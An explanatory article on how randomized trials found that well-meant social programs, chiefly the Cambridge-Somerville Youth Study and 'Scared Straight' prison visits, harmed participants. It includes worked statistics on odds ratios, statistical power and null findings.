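# Well-intentioned social programs that trials found harmful, and what they imply for AI

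## How can anyone tell that a program harmed the people it was meant to help?

A social program is an organised attempt to change how people's lives turn out, such as sending a counsellor to visit a boy who keeps getting into trouble, or a police officer to teach schoolchildren to refuse drugs. Capable people design these programs, and those who deliver them are usually sure that they help. In some cases, researchers later compared the participants with similar people who had received nothing, and found that the participants had done no better, or had done worse. Researchers have now begun to make the same comparison for AI systems that tutor, counsel or keep people company.

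Harm caused by the help itself is called iatrogenic, a medical term from the Greek *iatros*, a physician. Merriam-Webster dates the word's first known use to 1920. Morris, McCloskey and Bulman (2022), in *Iatrogenesis in the Context of Residential Dementia Care*, trace its first explicit use in medical literature to a 1924 psychiatry textbook by Bleuler, who was referring to patients who reacted badly to hearing a doctor's diagnosis. Doctors returned to the idea after the Second World War, when careless prescribing of penicillin injured many patients, and the philosopher Ivan Illich later used it to criticize modern medicine as a whole. A variant, "sociatrogenic", entered social work once researchers there began to doubt the adage that "doing something is better than doing nothing at all".

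### The missing comparison

A counsellor who has worked with a boy for two years may know a good deal about what became of him. What the counsellor cannot know is what would have become of him if the two had never met, and the effect of the counselling is the difference between those two lives. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". Building on work by the statistician Donald Rubin, Holland wrote Yₜ(u) for the outcome that person u would have with the treatment, and Y꜀(u) for the outcome that the same person would have under the alternative, the control condition. The effect on that person is

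Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u)

and only one of the two terms ever happens. Holland's own example is a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic course. The child's test score at the end is there for anyone to see. The score that the same child would have had after the ordinary course is not, and never will be.

In daily life people get around this problem by assuming that things would otherwise have stayed as they were. When someone flicks a switch and the light comes on, they conclude that the switch turned it on, because the room was dark a moment before and would presumably have stayed dark. Holland points out that this inference rests entirely on that assumption, and would be weak if the light had been flickering on and off all evening. The assumption is much less safe for a thirteen-year-old. By the time a two-year program ends he is fifteen, perhaps at another school and with other friends,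 so his past is a poor guide to how he would have fared without the program.

Holland's statistical solution is to estimate the average effect over a population instead of the effect on each person. The average effect is the mean of Yₜ minus the mean of Y꜀, and the first mean can be estimated from people who get the program and the second from a control group. An average effect of zero doesn't distinguish a program that did nothing from one that helped some people and harmed as many others to the same degree. The effect is also relative to whatever the control group got, so a trial against no help at all measures something different from a trial against the usual services.

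### Why chance should decide who gets help

A control group is useful only to the extent that it resembles the treated group. If a program takes the boys whose teachers worry about them most, those boys would probably have got into more trouble even without it, and a harmless program will look harmful. If it takes boys whose parents ask for it, the error is likely to be in the opposite direction, and a harmful program may look helpful. Analysts can adjust only for differences that someone measured.

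A randomized trial deals with this by letting chance decide who gets the program. A coin toss has no connection with a boy's temper, parents or friends, so these tend to be similar across the two groups, whether or not anyone recorded them, and more so as the number of boys grows. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) describes how this was done in the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which began counselling boys in Massachusetts in 1939. Psychologists matched the boys in pairs on 142 variables, then tossed a coin within each pair. The average age was 9.8 years in both groups, but 55.7 percent of the treated boys had both parents present, against 62.5 percent of the controls. Chance always leaves some differences like this, but statisticians can calculate how large an apparent effect they might plausibly produce, which they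 cannot do when a teacher or parent made the choice.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical trial, researchers study 200 boys who have already been in trouble with the police. They randomly assign 100 of them to a mentoring program and leave the other 100 alone. Two years later, they look up the boys' police records.

| | Reoffended | Did not | Risk | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated (100) | 40 | 60 | 40/100 = 0.40 | 40/60 = 0.67 |
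| Control (100) | 28 | 72 | 28/100 = 0.28 | 28/72 = 0.39 |

Sixty of the mentors' hundred boys have stayed out of trouble, but the second row shows that 72 would probably have done so without a mentor. The mentors see only the first row, so to them the program looks like it has a 60 percent success rate.

*Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024), a chapter of the handbook that the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane publishes for its reviewers, defines the usual ways to measure such a gap. The risk difference is 0.40 − 0.28 = 0.12, or twelve extra reoffenders for every hundred boys treated. This is a net figure. The program may have led twelve boys to reoffend, or it may have led twenty to reoffend and stopped eight others from doing so, and we can't tell which from these data. The risk ratio is 0.40 / 0.28 = 1.43, so the treated boys were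 43 percent more likely to reoffend. The odds ratio is the treated boys' odds of reoffending divided by the untreated boys' odds, or (0.40 / 0.60) / (0.28 / 0.72) = 1.71.

An odds ratio of 1.71 means that the odds of trouble were 71 percent higher, while the risk ratio of 1.43 means that trouble was 43 percent more likely. Higgins and colleagues call it quite common for published work to misread an odds ratio as a risk ratio. The mistake exaggerates the effect most when the outcome is common, with risks above about 20 percent. For rare outcomes, the odds ratio and the risk ratio are nearly equal. Researchers accept the odds ratio partly because it gives consistent results whether they count people who got into trouble or people who stayed out. The odds ratio for staying out is 0.58, which is 1 divided by 1.71. The risk ratio for staying out is 0.83, which is not 1 divided by 1.43, so a risk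 ratio depends on which outcome the analyst chose to count.

A confidence interval helps judge whether chance alone could have produced the gap. Ratios run from 0 to infinity, with "no effect" at 1. A halving (0.5) and a doubling (2) therefore average to 1.25 instead of 1, so statisticians work with logarithms. The natural logarithm of 1.71 is 0.539. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary if the trial were repeated many times, is the square root of 1/40 + 1/60 + 1/28 + 1/72, or 0.302. The 95% confidence interval is 0.539 ± 1.96 × 0.302, or −0.053 to 1.131, which converts back to ratios of about 0.95 to 3.10.

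The data are reasonably compatible with a program that very slightly reduces the odds of reoffending and with one that triples them. Because the interval includes 1, researchers conventionally call the result "not statistically significant", or a null finding.

### What a null finding leaves open

The invented trial failed to show a difference in reoffending, which is much weaker than showing that there is none. Its best estimate is still that the program raised the odds of reoffending by 71 percent. Yet a report on the trial might say that mentoring "had no effect on reoffending". Altman and Bland (1995) warned against this inference in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, but Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, cites an estimate that around half of scientific papers report non-significant results as if they indicated no effect.

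The trial is too small to detect even a serious harm reliably. Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect a real effect. If the true reoffending rates were 40 and 28 percent, a trial of 200 boys would find a statistically significant difference only about 43 percent of the time. To raise that chance to 80 percent, the researchers would need roughly 240 boys in each group. Rare harms require much larger trials. If a program doubled the risk of a disaster from 1 to 2 in 100, a trial with 80 percent power would need about 2,300 people in each group.

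Many medical trials are underpowered. Altman and Bland cite a survey of 71 trials with non-significant results from a leading medical journal. Only 30 percent of them were large enough to have a 90 percent chance of detecting even a 50 percent difference between treatments. Altman and Bland also discuss drugs that dissolve blood clots, mostly streptokinase, given after a heart attack. Only five of 24 trials had found a significant effect. When researchers combined the trials, they found that the drugs cut deaths by 22 percent, a benefit doctors had been slow to recognise. Trials that are too small can miss a harm in the same way.

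Combining trials in this way is called meta-analysis. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a weighted average of the trials' estimates. In the most common method, each trial's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, so a trial with half the standard error counts four times as much. Suppose a second city repeats the mentoring trial and gets the same counts. The pooled odds ratio is still 1.71, but its interval narrows to about 1.13 to 2.61. Because that interval excludes 1, the pooled result is a finding of harm, even though each trial alone was a null finding. Someone who only tallied the verdicts would count two null findings and might become more confident that the program is harmless.

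The invented odds ratio is close to a real one. Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2022), in *'Scared Straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency*, pooled seven trials of prison visits for teenagers and found an odds ratio of 1.68, with a confidence interval from 1.20 to 2.36. But Deeks and colleagues warn that pooling can be seriously misleading if the trials were biased, if they differed too much from one another, or if trials with unwelcome results were never published.

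A null finding can still be informative if the confidence interval is narrow enough. Halsey recommends deciding beforehand on the smallest difference that would matter, then checking whether the whole interval lies within that distance of zero. If differences under 5 percentage points are too small to matter, the trial of 200 boys leaves the question open, because its interval for the risk difference runs from about −1 to +25 points. If there had been 4,000 boys, with 29 percent of the treated and 28 percent of the controls reoffending, the interval would run from −1.8 to +3.8 points. It would then be fair to conclude that the program has, on average, no effect on reoffending large enough to matter.

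"No evidence of harm" can also mean that nobody has looked. Altman and Bland think it reasonable to withhold a new treatment until there is positive evidence for it, but they doubt that a lack of evidence justifies doing nothing about a suspected danger to public health. This matters for any program already running in thousands of schools.

### Scores, dropouts and the passage of time

Many outcomes are questionnaire scores, for which researchers usually report an effect size, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation. If treated pupils average 22 on a depression scale and controls average 20, with a standard deviation of 10, the effect size is 0.2. This positive number means the treated pupils did worse, because higher scores on this scale mean more symptoms, but on a wellbeing scale it would mean they did better.

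Analysts should count everyone in the group to which chance assigned them, including those who dropped out. Suppose 40 of the 100 mentored boys reoffended, compared with 28 percent of the control group. If 20 mentored boys quit in the first month and 14 of them reoffended, leaving them out lowers the mentored group's rate to 26 out of 80, or 32.5 percent, and removes most of the gap. But the control group still includes boys who would have quit, so the two groups are no longer comparable. A related mistake is to treat pupils as independent when chance assigned whole schools or classes. Pupils in one school resemble one another, so this analysis will usually produce an interval that is too narrow.

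Whether a program appears harmful can depend on how long researchers follow the participants. Researchers who traced the Cambridge-Somerville boys in 1948 and 1956 found no effect on crime, but those who traced them again about thirty years after the program found harm.

### How the main cases sort

The evidence of harm is much stronger in some of the best-known cases than in others, and one program can belong in different rows for different outcomes.

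| State of the evidence | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Harm supported by several trials | Prison visits meant to frighten teenagers out of crime | Petrosino and colleagues pooled seven trials: odds ratio 1.68 (1.20 to 2.36) |
| Null on average | D.A.R.E., the drug education that police officers teach in schools; military-style camps for young offenders | Pooled results lie close to no effect |
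| Harm in some subgroups | Mindfulness lessons for whole school classes | No average benefit, and signs of worse results among some pupils already at higher risk |
| Harm that later analysis disputed | Early deaths among the men whom the Cambridge-Somerville study had counselled as boys | An excess at the thirty-year follow-up; 72 years on, Welsh and colleagues found no significant difference (risk ratio for death before 40: 1.15, interval 0.55 to 2.43) |

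## Did the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study harm the boys it counselled?

Richard Clarke Cabot, the study's founder, was a physician who taught clinical medicine and social ethics at Harvard. In 1905 he had started the first medical social work program in the United States (Welsh, Podolsky and Zane, 2020, *Between medicine and criminology*). He turned his attention to delinquency partly because of a 1930 book by the criminologists Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck, who had traced men from the Massachusetts Reformatory and found that 80 percent offended again within five to fifteen years. According to *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022), the figure appalled Cabot, and the next year he told a conference of social workers that the treatment of juvenile delinquency was "bad, wasteful, and ineffective". He wanted to reach boys before they got into trouble with the law.

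Cabot called his alternative "directed friendship". Each boy would have a paid counsellor, usually a trained social worker, who would visit him at home, take an interest in him for years and help his parents. The counsellors took boys on trips, tutored them, played games with them and encouraged them to go to church. More than half the boys had tutoring, over 100 received medical or psychiatric attention, and almost half went to summer camp. Cabot paid for the program through a foundation named after his late wife, which provided $500,000 in 1935 money. He died in May 1939, less than four weeks before the program officially began.

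Schools made about three quarters of the referrals. From 1,953 boys, the staff chose 650 from working-class neighbourhoods, aged 5 to 13. They included about as many "average" boys as "difficult" ones, so that taking part would not label a boy as a delinquent. Psychologists then matched the 650 into 325 pairs of "diagnostic twins". Many researchers at the time trusted careful matching more than chance, but Cabot also wanted chance to decide which twin to help, because he worried that a person might favour the same kind of boy every time.

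Counsellors visited on average twice a month for about five and a half years, while the control group got no special services. Cabot had planned for the program to last ten years. The Second World War brought petrol rationing and other shortages, and in 1942 the staff cut the study to 253 pairs, dropping a control boy whenever they dropped the treated boy he was matched with. The program closed at the end of 1945.

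### No effect in 1948 or 1956

Edwin Powers, the study's director, and Helen Witmer carried out the first follow-up in 1948, when the participants were between 14 and 22. They checked court records for all 325 original pairs and found that 96 treated boys and 92 controls had appeared in court. The treated boys faced more charges (264 against 216), but fewer of them had gone to institutions for older offenders (8 against 15). None of these differences was reliable. The 95% interval for the difference in court appearances, ignoring the pairing, runs from about −6 to +8 percentage points, so a large benefit was already unlikely. According to *Deviancy training* (Gottfredson, 2010), the people involved still thought that the benefits would probably show as the boys grew up.

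Joan McCord, then a graduate student at Harvard, and her husband William McCord evaluated the program again in 1956, when the men were in their twenties. Of the 253 men in each group, 107 treated men and 95 controls had been convicted of a serious crime, but the treated men had fewer convictions in total (315 against 344). About 10 percent of participants had become alcoholics, with no significant difference between the groups. The result mattered beyond this program because the treatment relied on many of the ordinary practices of welfare work, as McCord and McCord (1959) pointed out in *A Follow-up Report on the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study*.

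Like the 1948 result, this was a null finding that did not rule out harm. The gap of 12 men is 4.7 percentage points, and the interval runs from about −4 to +13.

### What McCord found thirty years on

Joan McCord went back to the men in 1975. Her son Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, who helped trace them, said in the Freakonomics Radio episode *When Helping Hurts* that she was convinced the program had benefits and that computers would let her find them. By 1979 her team had located 98 percent of the 506 participants. One man's whole family told Richard Parente, a research assistant, that the man had died in a car accident in Canada. McCord would not accept a death without documents, and after more than a year Parente found the man alive in Cambridge and interviewed him.

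When the results came out, McCord was surprised enough to redo the analysis from scratch. She published a first set in 1978, some of which Gottfredson reports:

| Outcome | Treated | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Had died | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Had received treatment for alcoholism | 7% | 8% |
| Had been in a mental hospital for another illness | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Had committed at least two crimes, among men with a criminal record | 78% | 67% |
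| Had a white-collar or professional job, among men who returned a questionnaire | 29% | 43% |

McCord found that equal numbers of treated and control men had been convicted of a crime, but the treated men did worse on several other measures. Among the men who had died, the treated men had died six years younger on average. Among those who had been in mental hospitals, the treated men had more serious diagnoses. In questionnaires, treated men more often reported alcoholism and stress-related illnesses such as high blood pressure and heart trouble, though fewer than half of each group answered (113 treated men and 122 controls). The groups did not differ on many other outcomes, including leisure, political views and general satisfaction with life.

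The study's findings are more mixed than is often claimed. In the 1978 results, the treated men were no more likely than the controls to have died, been convicted or entered a mental hospital. Yet Sayre-McCord told Freakonomics Radio that the treated men did significantly worse on "all seven measures", including length of life, crime and mental health.

The clearest evidence of harm came in a second report, *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program* (McCord, 1981). It combined several bad outcomes into one measure: a conviction for a serious crime, death before the age of 35, or a diagnosis of alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression. Forty-two percent of the treated men had at least one of these, compared with 32 percent of the controls. For groups of this size, the interval around that ten-point difference is roughly 1 to 19 points, again ignoring the pairing.

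### How well the finding of harm holds up

One criticism is that McCord's 1978 analysis compared all the treated men and controls she had found, even where a man's matched partner was missing. This can distort the comparison if the men missing from one group differ from those missing from the other, and removing both members of a broken pair guards against it. Welsh and colleagues do not know why McCord didn't do so. But only 12 treated men and 14 controls were missing, which leaves little scope for distortion, and in 1981 McCord did keep the pairs together. By then 12 men were missing, each from a different pair, so she used the other 241 pairs and still found harm. Zimmerman, Welsh and Zane later described to a criminology conference a reanalysis of the men's offending at about age 45, using different measures of its type, frequency and seriousness. It does not seem to have led to a published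 result.

The finding on repeat offending is weaker than it looks because it counts only men with at least one offence. Random assignment made the full groups comparable, but not necessarily the offenders within them. If counselling had stopped some boys from committing the one minor offence of their lives, repeaters would make up a larger share of the remaining offenders, although nobody had become worse. This explanation doesn't fit well here, since it should have left fewer treated men with records, and the numbers were equal. Still, it would be safer to count repeat offenders as a share of all the men in each group. If 70 percent of each group had a record (an assumed figure), about 55 percent of treated men and 47 percent of controls would be repeat offenders. The interval for that difference would be about −1 to +16 points, so this would be a null finding that leaned towards harm.

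McCord also examined many outcomes. When researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes of a program that does nothing, they have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. But all seven significant differences that McCord found favoured the controls, and seven unrelated false alarms would all point towards harm only once in 128 times. However, heavy drinking, poor health, worse jobs and unhappiness at work tend to affect the same men, so these results amount to far fewer than seven separate pieces of evidence. And if the treated boys had been slightly worse off from the start, that alone could have pushed all of the results in the same direction.

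The treated boys may have been slightly worse off than the controls before the program began. Powers and Witmer compared the groups on 20 of the variables used for matching and reported no significant differences. Gottfredson noticed that the differences in the same data, though small, favoured the controls on 19 of the 20. If each difference were independent and equally likely to favour either group, at least that many would favour the controls about once in 50,000 trials. The variables overlap, so the true odds are much less extreme, but testing one variable at a time would miss a consistent small disadvantage. Some background figures in the paper by Welsh and colleagues on the men's deaths fit this pattern. Among the boys whose father's occupation the staff had recorded, 15.2 percent of the controls had a father in professional or white-collar work, compared with 9.8 percent of the treated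 boys. This makes the later gap in the sons' own jobs less surprising. Other figures went the opposite way. For example, 18.7 percent of the controls' fathers were unemployed, compared with 7.9 percent of the treated boys' fathers.

The imbalance may have come from the way the boys were assigned. Accounts of the study usually describe a coin toss within each pair, but Gottfredson, drawing on Powers and Witmer's 1951 book, reports that only 12 pairs had their own toss. Eight boys went straight into counselling because the program was under pressure to start, and the staff found matches for them afterwards. The staff arranged most of the remaining pairs into about 45 sets, typically of eight or nine pairs, listed each set in two columns, and tossed once to decide which column would get help. Another 40 boys were placed in the same group as a brother. So no more than about 60 tosses decided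 the assignment of most of the 650 boys. If the psychologists tended to list the more troubled boy of each pair in the same column throughout a set, there were far fewer tosses to even that out than if every pair had had its own.

The wartime cut is probably the more serious problem. Welsh and colleagues say the staff decided whom to drop by the boy's cooperativeness, the effort counsellors had already spent on him, and how far away his family had moved. Gottfredson adds that the staff dropped boys with "relatively few needs" and none who were "difficult". They retired about 65 treated boys because they had adjusted well since the study began. Each boy's twin was dropped with him, which kept the groups equal in size, and Welsh and colleagues argue in their 2019 paper that this deals with concerns about uneven losses. But the staff chose which pairs to drop based on how the treated boy was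 doing, not his twin.

Retiring these boys could make a program that had no effect look harmful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that counselling does nothing and that 100 of the 325 boys in each group will eventually get into serious trouble. The staff then retire 65 treated boys who are doing well, only 7 of whom will ever get into trouble. Their 65 matched controls, who also leave the comparison, have similar backgrounds but weren't picked for good behaviour, and 17 of them will get into trouble. That leaves 93 troubled men among the remaining 260 treated (36 percent) and 83 among the 260 controls (32 percent). The size of this gap depends on the invented figures, but its direction doesn't. It is about as large as the real gap in convictions in 1956 and less than half as large as the ten-point gap in 1981. Of these comparisons, only the 1948 count of court appearances included all 325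 pairs, and it came out almost even.

So the study is good evidence that directed friendship did not substantially reduce crime, but weaker evidence that it did harm. The ten-point gap in 1981 is hard to dismiss, since it draws on official records as well as diagnoses and covers nearly all the men. But its interval reaches almost to zero, McCord had already seen most of the data when she combined the outcomes, and both the baseline differences and the wartime cut would have made the treated men look worse. Some harm is perhaps more likely than not, but one could reasonably put the true average effect close to zero.

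### Deaths after 72 years

The first of the fourth follow-up's two phases is complete and covers deaths. By the end of 2017, 446 of the 506 men had died and 18 were missing. Thirteen of the missing men were controls, which made the number of deaths among controls look lower than it was, so Welsh and colleagues used only the 235 pairs with neither man missing. In those pairs, 220 treated men and 210 controls had died, a risk ratio of 1.05 with an interval from 0.99 to 1.11.

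That figure is not very informative, because when about nine in ten men in both groups are dead, the ratio has to be close to 1, however different their lives were. The hazard ratio is a better measure because it compares how fast the two groups died over the whole period. It was 1.18, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.41, so the treated men died at an 18 percent higher rate. This is another null finding that leans towards harm. The median age at death was 69 for the treated men and 70 for the controls.

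McCord's earlier claim was about deaths before 35, so later deaths cannot undo it. Welsh and colleagues used age cut-offs from 40 to 65 and found no significant excess of deaths among the treated men at any of them. Before 40, 18 treated men and 14 controls had died, or 15 and 13 in the complete pairs. With so few deaths, moving the cut-off by five years can make a difference appear or vanish, which suggests that the excess of early deaths was always a fragile result. Welsh and colleagues write that it "may have been a singular event". David Farrington and David Hawkins, commenting on the paper, suggested that the original effects had been rather weak.

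The paper has no bearing on whether counselling led to more crime, drinking or mental illness by middle age. Those findings depend on the data from the 1970s.

### McCord's explanations

McCord offered four explanations in 1978. Spending years with middle-class adults might have given the boys values that clashed with those of the people around them, and the conflict might have made them ill later. They might have come to depend on help and resented losing it when the program stopped. The counsellors' attention might have led them to expect more from life than they got. Or the boys might have learned to see themselves as people who needed help.

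In 1981, McCord tested these ideas as far as the questionnaires allowed and found some support only for the one about expectations. Treated men were more likely to be dissatisfied with their jobs and marriages. She argued that the program had raised their hopes without giving them the means to fulfil them, and that disillusionment then contributed to drinking, crime and illness. The evidence for this is thin, partly because nobody had measured the boys' expectations when the program ended. The dissatisfaction could also just as easily be a result of the harm as its cause, since a man who drinks heavily or has a poor job may well be dissatisfied for that reason. There is even less evidence for the idea about dependence, although Sayre-McCord, who finds it plausible, told Freakonomics Radio that longer treatment went with more damage. Counsellors had some say in who stayed and kept the boys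 who seemed to need the program most, so this pattern would be likely even if the counselling had no effect.

In 1951, Witmer suspected instead that the program had helped boys who already had other support and harmed many of those who were seriously maladjusted, and that the two effects cancelled out. McCord's data did not fit this explanation, because the program's apparent effect did not vary with how likely a boy had seemed at the start to become delinquent.

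The best-known explanation came later, in 1999, when Thomas Dishion, McCord and François Poulin looked at the boys whom counsellors had sent to summer camp. Counselling was mostly one-to-one, but at camp the boys spent a lot of loosely supervised time together, when they could impress one another with stories of breaking rules. This process is called peer contagion, or deviancy training. Boys who went to camp once did no worse than their matched controls. For boys who went more than once, the ratio of bad outcomes was 10 to 1 against them.

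That ratio presumably compares the pairs in which only the treated boy turned out badly with the pairs in which only his match did. It can't mean ten times the risk, because about a third of all the control men had a bad outcome, and ten times that is more than 100%. Welsh told Freakonomics Radio that some 60 or 70 boys had gone to camp in more than one year. The ten-point gap of 1981 amounts to about 24 men in 241 pairs. For repeated camps to account for all of it, more than a third of these boys would have had to turn out badly because of camp. This is possible, but it would be a remarkably strong effect for a few summers.

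Counsellors chose who went to camp after a coin toss had assigned the boys to groups. A counsellor who saw a boy drifting into bad company might have been especially keen to get him out of the city for the summer, and keener still the next year. The matched boy in the control group had the same background, but no one had singled him out for getting worse. The comparison would then show a large harm even if camp itself had done none. Dishion, McCord and Poulin did check whether the campers had seemed riskier at the start. Staff had predicted delinquency for 41 percent of those who ever went to camp and 33 percent of those who never went, a difference that was not significant. As Gottfredson points out, though, they did not give the figure for boys who went more than once, and a prediction made before the program could not reflect what counsellors noticed later. Also, no one recorded what the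 boys talked about at camp. Gottfredson calls the finding "provocative" and considers the theory persuasive, largely because of other research on delinquent friends.

Welsh, the study's current director, is more confident. In an undated Northeastern University article, *New book from Northeastern professor looks at history of groundbreaking criminology study*, he says the camp explanation "has really held". Welsh (2025), in *The Longitudinal‐Experimental Design and the Development and Prevention of Criminal Offending*, also presents peer influence as a mechanism the study supports. But that article relies on data researchers had already analysed, and it doesn't solve the problem of how counsellors chose the campers. Solving it would have required a trial that chose them by lottery.

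### The missing follow-up of crime in old age

Welsh's team has been working on a second phase of the latest follow-up, which would extend the comparison of criminal records to cover the men's whole lives. This could show whether the treated men kept offending for longer, and it would let the team recount repeat offenders among all the men instead of only those with a record. It would not remove the effects of the 1942 cut unless the team also traced the 72 pairs that staff dropped.

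No results from this phase appear to have come out. *Between Medicine and Criminology*, the book by Welsh and two co-authors described in the Northeastern article, is a history of Cabot and the making of the study. A second book, by Welsh and Steven Zane, is to cover the 75-year follow-up. Zane (2025), in a curriculum vitae from August, lists it as "under contract" with Oxford University Press for 2026.

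## Do prison visits and military-style camps keep young people out of crime?

The evidence that directed friendship did harm comes from a single trial, whereas nine different teams have each run a randomized trial of prison visits for teenagers. The visits usually last a few hours and are meant to show young people who are in trouble, or likely to get into it, where crime leads.

The best-known prison-visit program began in 1975 at a prison in New Jersey, where men serving life sentences met groups of visitors aged 11 to 18. The prisoners shouted at them and told stories, often exaggerated, of rape and murder. The program was meant to deter teenagers from further offending by making them afraid of prison. Petrosino and colleagues reviewed all nine trials of such programs in *'Scared straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency*, and think it unsurprising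 that the idea caught on. It appealed to people who wanted to get tough on crime, it let prisoners do something useful, and one program in Maryland cost less than a dollar per participant.

The documentary *Scared Straight!* made the New Jersey program famous. It won an Oscar, and according to The Appeal's *Imprisoned People Can Do More than 'Scare' Kids 'Straight'*, *Saturday Night Live* parodied it as recently as the show's 50th anniversary broadcast. The film aired on American television in 1979 and reported that 16 of 17 teenagers had stayed out of trouble for three months after their visit. Without a control group, that is little evidence that the program worked. More than 30 jurisdictions soon copied it, and a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held hearings on it.

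### Nine trials of prison visits

Twelve years before the broadcast, the Michigan Department of Corrections had tested a milder version. It randomly assigned 60 delinquent boys either to two tours of a state reformatory, in groups of 15, or to no tour. Afterwards, 43 percent of the boys who had taken the tours were back in juvenile court for a new offence or for breaking probation, compared with 17 percent of the others. The department never published its report on the trial, a very short internal document that gave this result little attention.

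The criminologist James Finckenauer tested the New Jersey program itself, with 82 young people, some of whom had no record of delinquency. Over the next six months, 41 percent of those who went to the prison committed new offences, compared with 11 percent of the controls. This is the largest harm in any of the nine trials, but only eight of the eleven agencies that referred young people randomly assigned them correctly. If staff at the other three sent the children who worried them most to the prison, the visitors would have done worse even if the visits had no effect. Finckenauer tried to correct for this in further analyses and still found harm.

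The California program, called SQUIRES, had been running since 1964. It took boys aged 14 to 18, most of whom had several arrests, to a prison once a week for three weeks. On each visit they spent three hours in a confrontational session with prisoners. The program also included tours of the prison and photographs of prison violence. In a trial of 108 boys, police arrested 81 percent of the participants within a year, compared with 67 percent of the controls. The program seemed to do the most damage to boys with serious records. One result favoured the program: participants who were rearrested went an average of 4.1 months before their arrest, compared with 3.3 months for controls. But that comparison includes only boys who were rearrested, so it has the same weakness as McCord's count of repeat offenders.

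Seven of the trials reported what share of each group got into trouble again, or enough to calculate an odds ratio:

| Trial | Young people | Reoffended after visit | Reoffended without visit | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1967 | 60 | 43% | 17% | 3.75 (1.11 to 12.67) |
| Illinois, 1979 | 161 | 17% | 12% | 1.51 (0.61 to 3.77) |
| Michigan (JOLT), 1979 | 227 | not given | not given | 1.05 (0.54 to 2.07) |
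| Virginia, 1981 | 80 | 41% | 39% | 1.09 (0.44 to 2.66) |
| Texas, 1981 | 160, in four groups | 36% | 28% | 1.48 (0.57 to 3.83) |
| New Jersey, 1982 | 82 | 41% | 11% | 5.45 (1.65 to 18.02) |
| California, 1983 | 108 | 81% | 67% | 2.09 (0.86 to 5.09) |

The other two trials took place in Kansas (52 young people, 1986) and Mississippi (176, 1992). Petrosino and colleagues give a total of 946 young people for all nine trials, but their figures for the individual trials add up to 1,106. The difference of 160 matches the number of boys in the Texas trial, whom they seem to have left out by mistake.

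The pooled odds ratio of 1.68 (1.20 to 2.36) is a better guide than a tally of significant results, which would give two findings of harm (the first Michigan trial and the New Jersey trial) and five null findings. If 30 percent of a group would have reoffended without a prison visit, the pooled ratio implies that about 42 percent would do so after one, with a range of 34 to 50 percent. All seven odds ratios are above 1, and this agreement is informative because they come from separate groups of young people, whereas McCord's seven bad outcomes all described the same men.

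Petrosino and colleagues repeated the analysis without the trials they trusted least, using a method that allows the true effect to differ between programs. Without the New Jersey trial, the odds ratio falls to 1.47, with an interval from 1.03 to 2.11. The second Michigan trial was also suspect, because its researchers excluded everyone who did not turn up for the visit. Leaving out only that trial raises the odds ratio to 1.96 (1.25 to 3.08), and leaving out both gives 1.68 (1.10 to 2.58).

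A harsher test drops both trials that found significant harm. The pooled odds ratio of the remaining five is about 1.35, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.96, which is not statistically significant. This test is unfair because it excludes trials for their results rather than their methods. One of the excluded trials, from 1967, was the only one in which the reviewers could confirm that staff could not steer particular boys into one group. It was also the only one whose researchers reported that the people collecting the outcomes did not know who had gone on the tours. Still, much of the strength of the finding depends on the 142 young people in those two trials.

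The Kansas and Mississippi trials would probably have moved the average closer to 1 if the reviewers had been able to include them. In Mississippi, participants averaged 1.32 offences in the first year and controls averaged 1.25. The Kansas researchers found no difference in official records, although participants' own reports suggested an increase in crime.

The pooled figure also covers only trouble that reached official records by the first follow-up in each trial, usually within a year. In Texas, the boys' own accounts contradicted the records, with all three treated groups reporting less delinquency than the controls. The records are probably the more reliable measure, because boys who have just heard how terrible prison is may be less willing to admit to a crime, but they miss offences that police didn't notice. Nobody knows how long the effect lasted. In Virginia, the results at nine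 and twelve months favoured the boys who had visited the prison, but the researchers had lost track of 42 percent of the sample by nine months and 55 percent by twelve.

### Small, old and American

The trials were small, so the size of the harm is uncertain. But the whole pooled interval lies on the side of harm, so the small samples give little reason to expect a benefit.

Arnold Shapiro, who produced the original film, has objected that all the trials date from 1992 or earlier and that the programs have changed a lot since. Petrosino and colleagues replied by ordering the seven trials by date and noting that the harm did not shrink between 1967 and 1983. This is a weak answer, because a few small trials from before 1984 can't show what happens on a jail tour now.

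The programs in the trials differed from one another, and the milder ones were not reliably safer. In Michigan in 1967, boys simply toured a reformatory, and they did far worse than their controls. In Virginia, a guard locked the boys in a cell and prisoners then intimidated them for two hours, but the visit made almost no difference. Taking the shouting out of a program therefore doesn't guarantee that it is harmless. However, the Kansas and Mississippi programs were mainly educational and did no clear harm, so a similar visit today might do none either.

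Defenders of the programs object that the evidence is old. A new trial could settle this, but Petrosino and colleagues found none when they last searched, in December 2011. They doubt that an American government agency would fund one, because so many researchers and officials already believe that the visits are useless or harmful.

All nine trials took place in the United States, although Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany and Norway have run similar visits. The effect may well depend on what prisons are like and how readily police arrest teenagers. That is a reason to test the visits in other countries before relying on them, but it gives no particular reason to think they work better there.

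On this evidence, the visits probably increased recorded offending, though perhaps only modestly, and they are very unlikely to have reduced it enough to matter.

### Why the visits carried on

When the poor results from California came out, officials ended the evaluation and kept the program. In 2003, a year after Petrosino and colleagues first published their full review, the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring Chicago's public schools to set up a program called "Choices". The schools were to identify pupils at risk of committing crimes and take them on tours of state prisons.

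Television also helped promote the visits. A 1999 sequel to the film reported that 10 of 12 teenagers had committed no offences in the three months after their visit, again with no control group. Shapiro then created a weekly series, *Beyond Scared Straight*, which became the A&E channel's highest-rated program ever. In 2011, activists petitioned the channel to cancel it, arguing that the visits broke a federal law against bringing children into adult jails.

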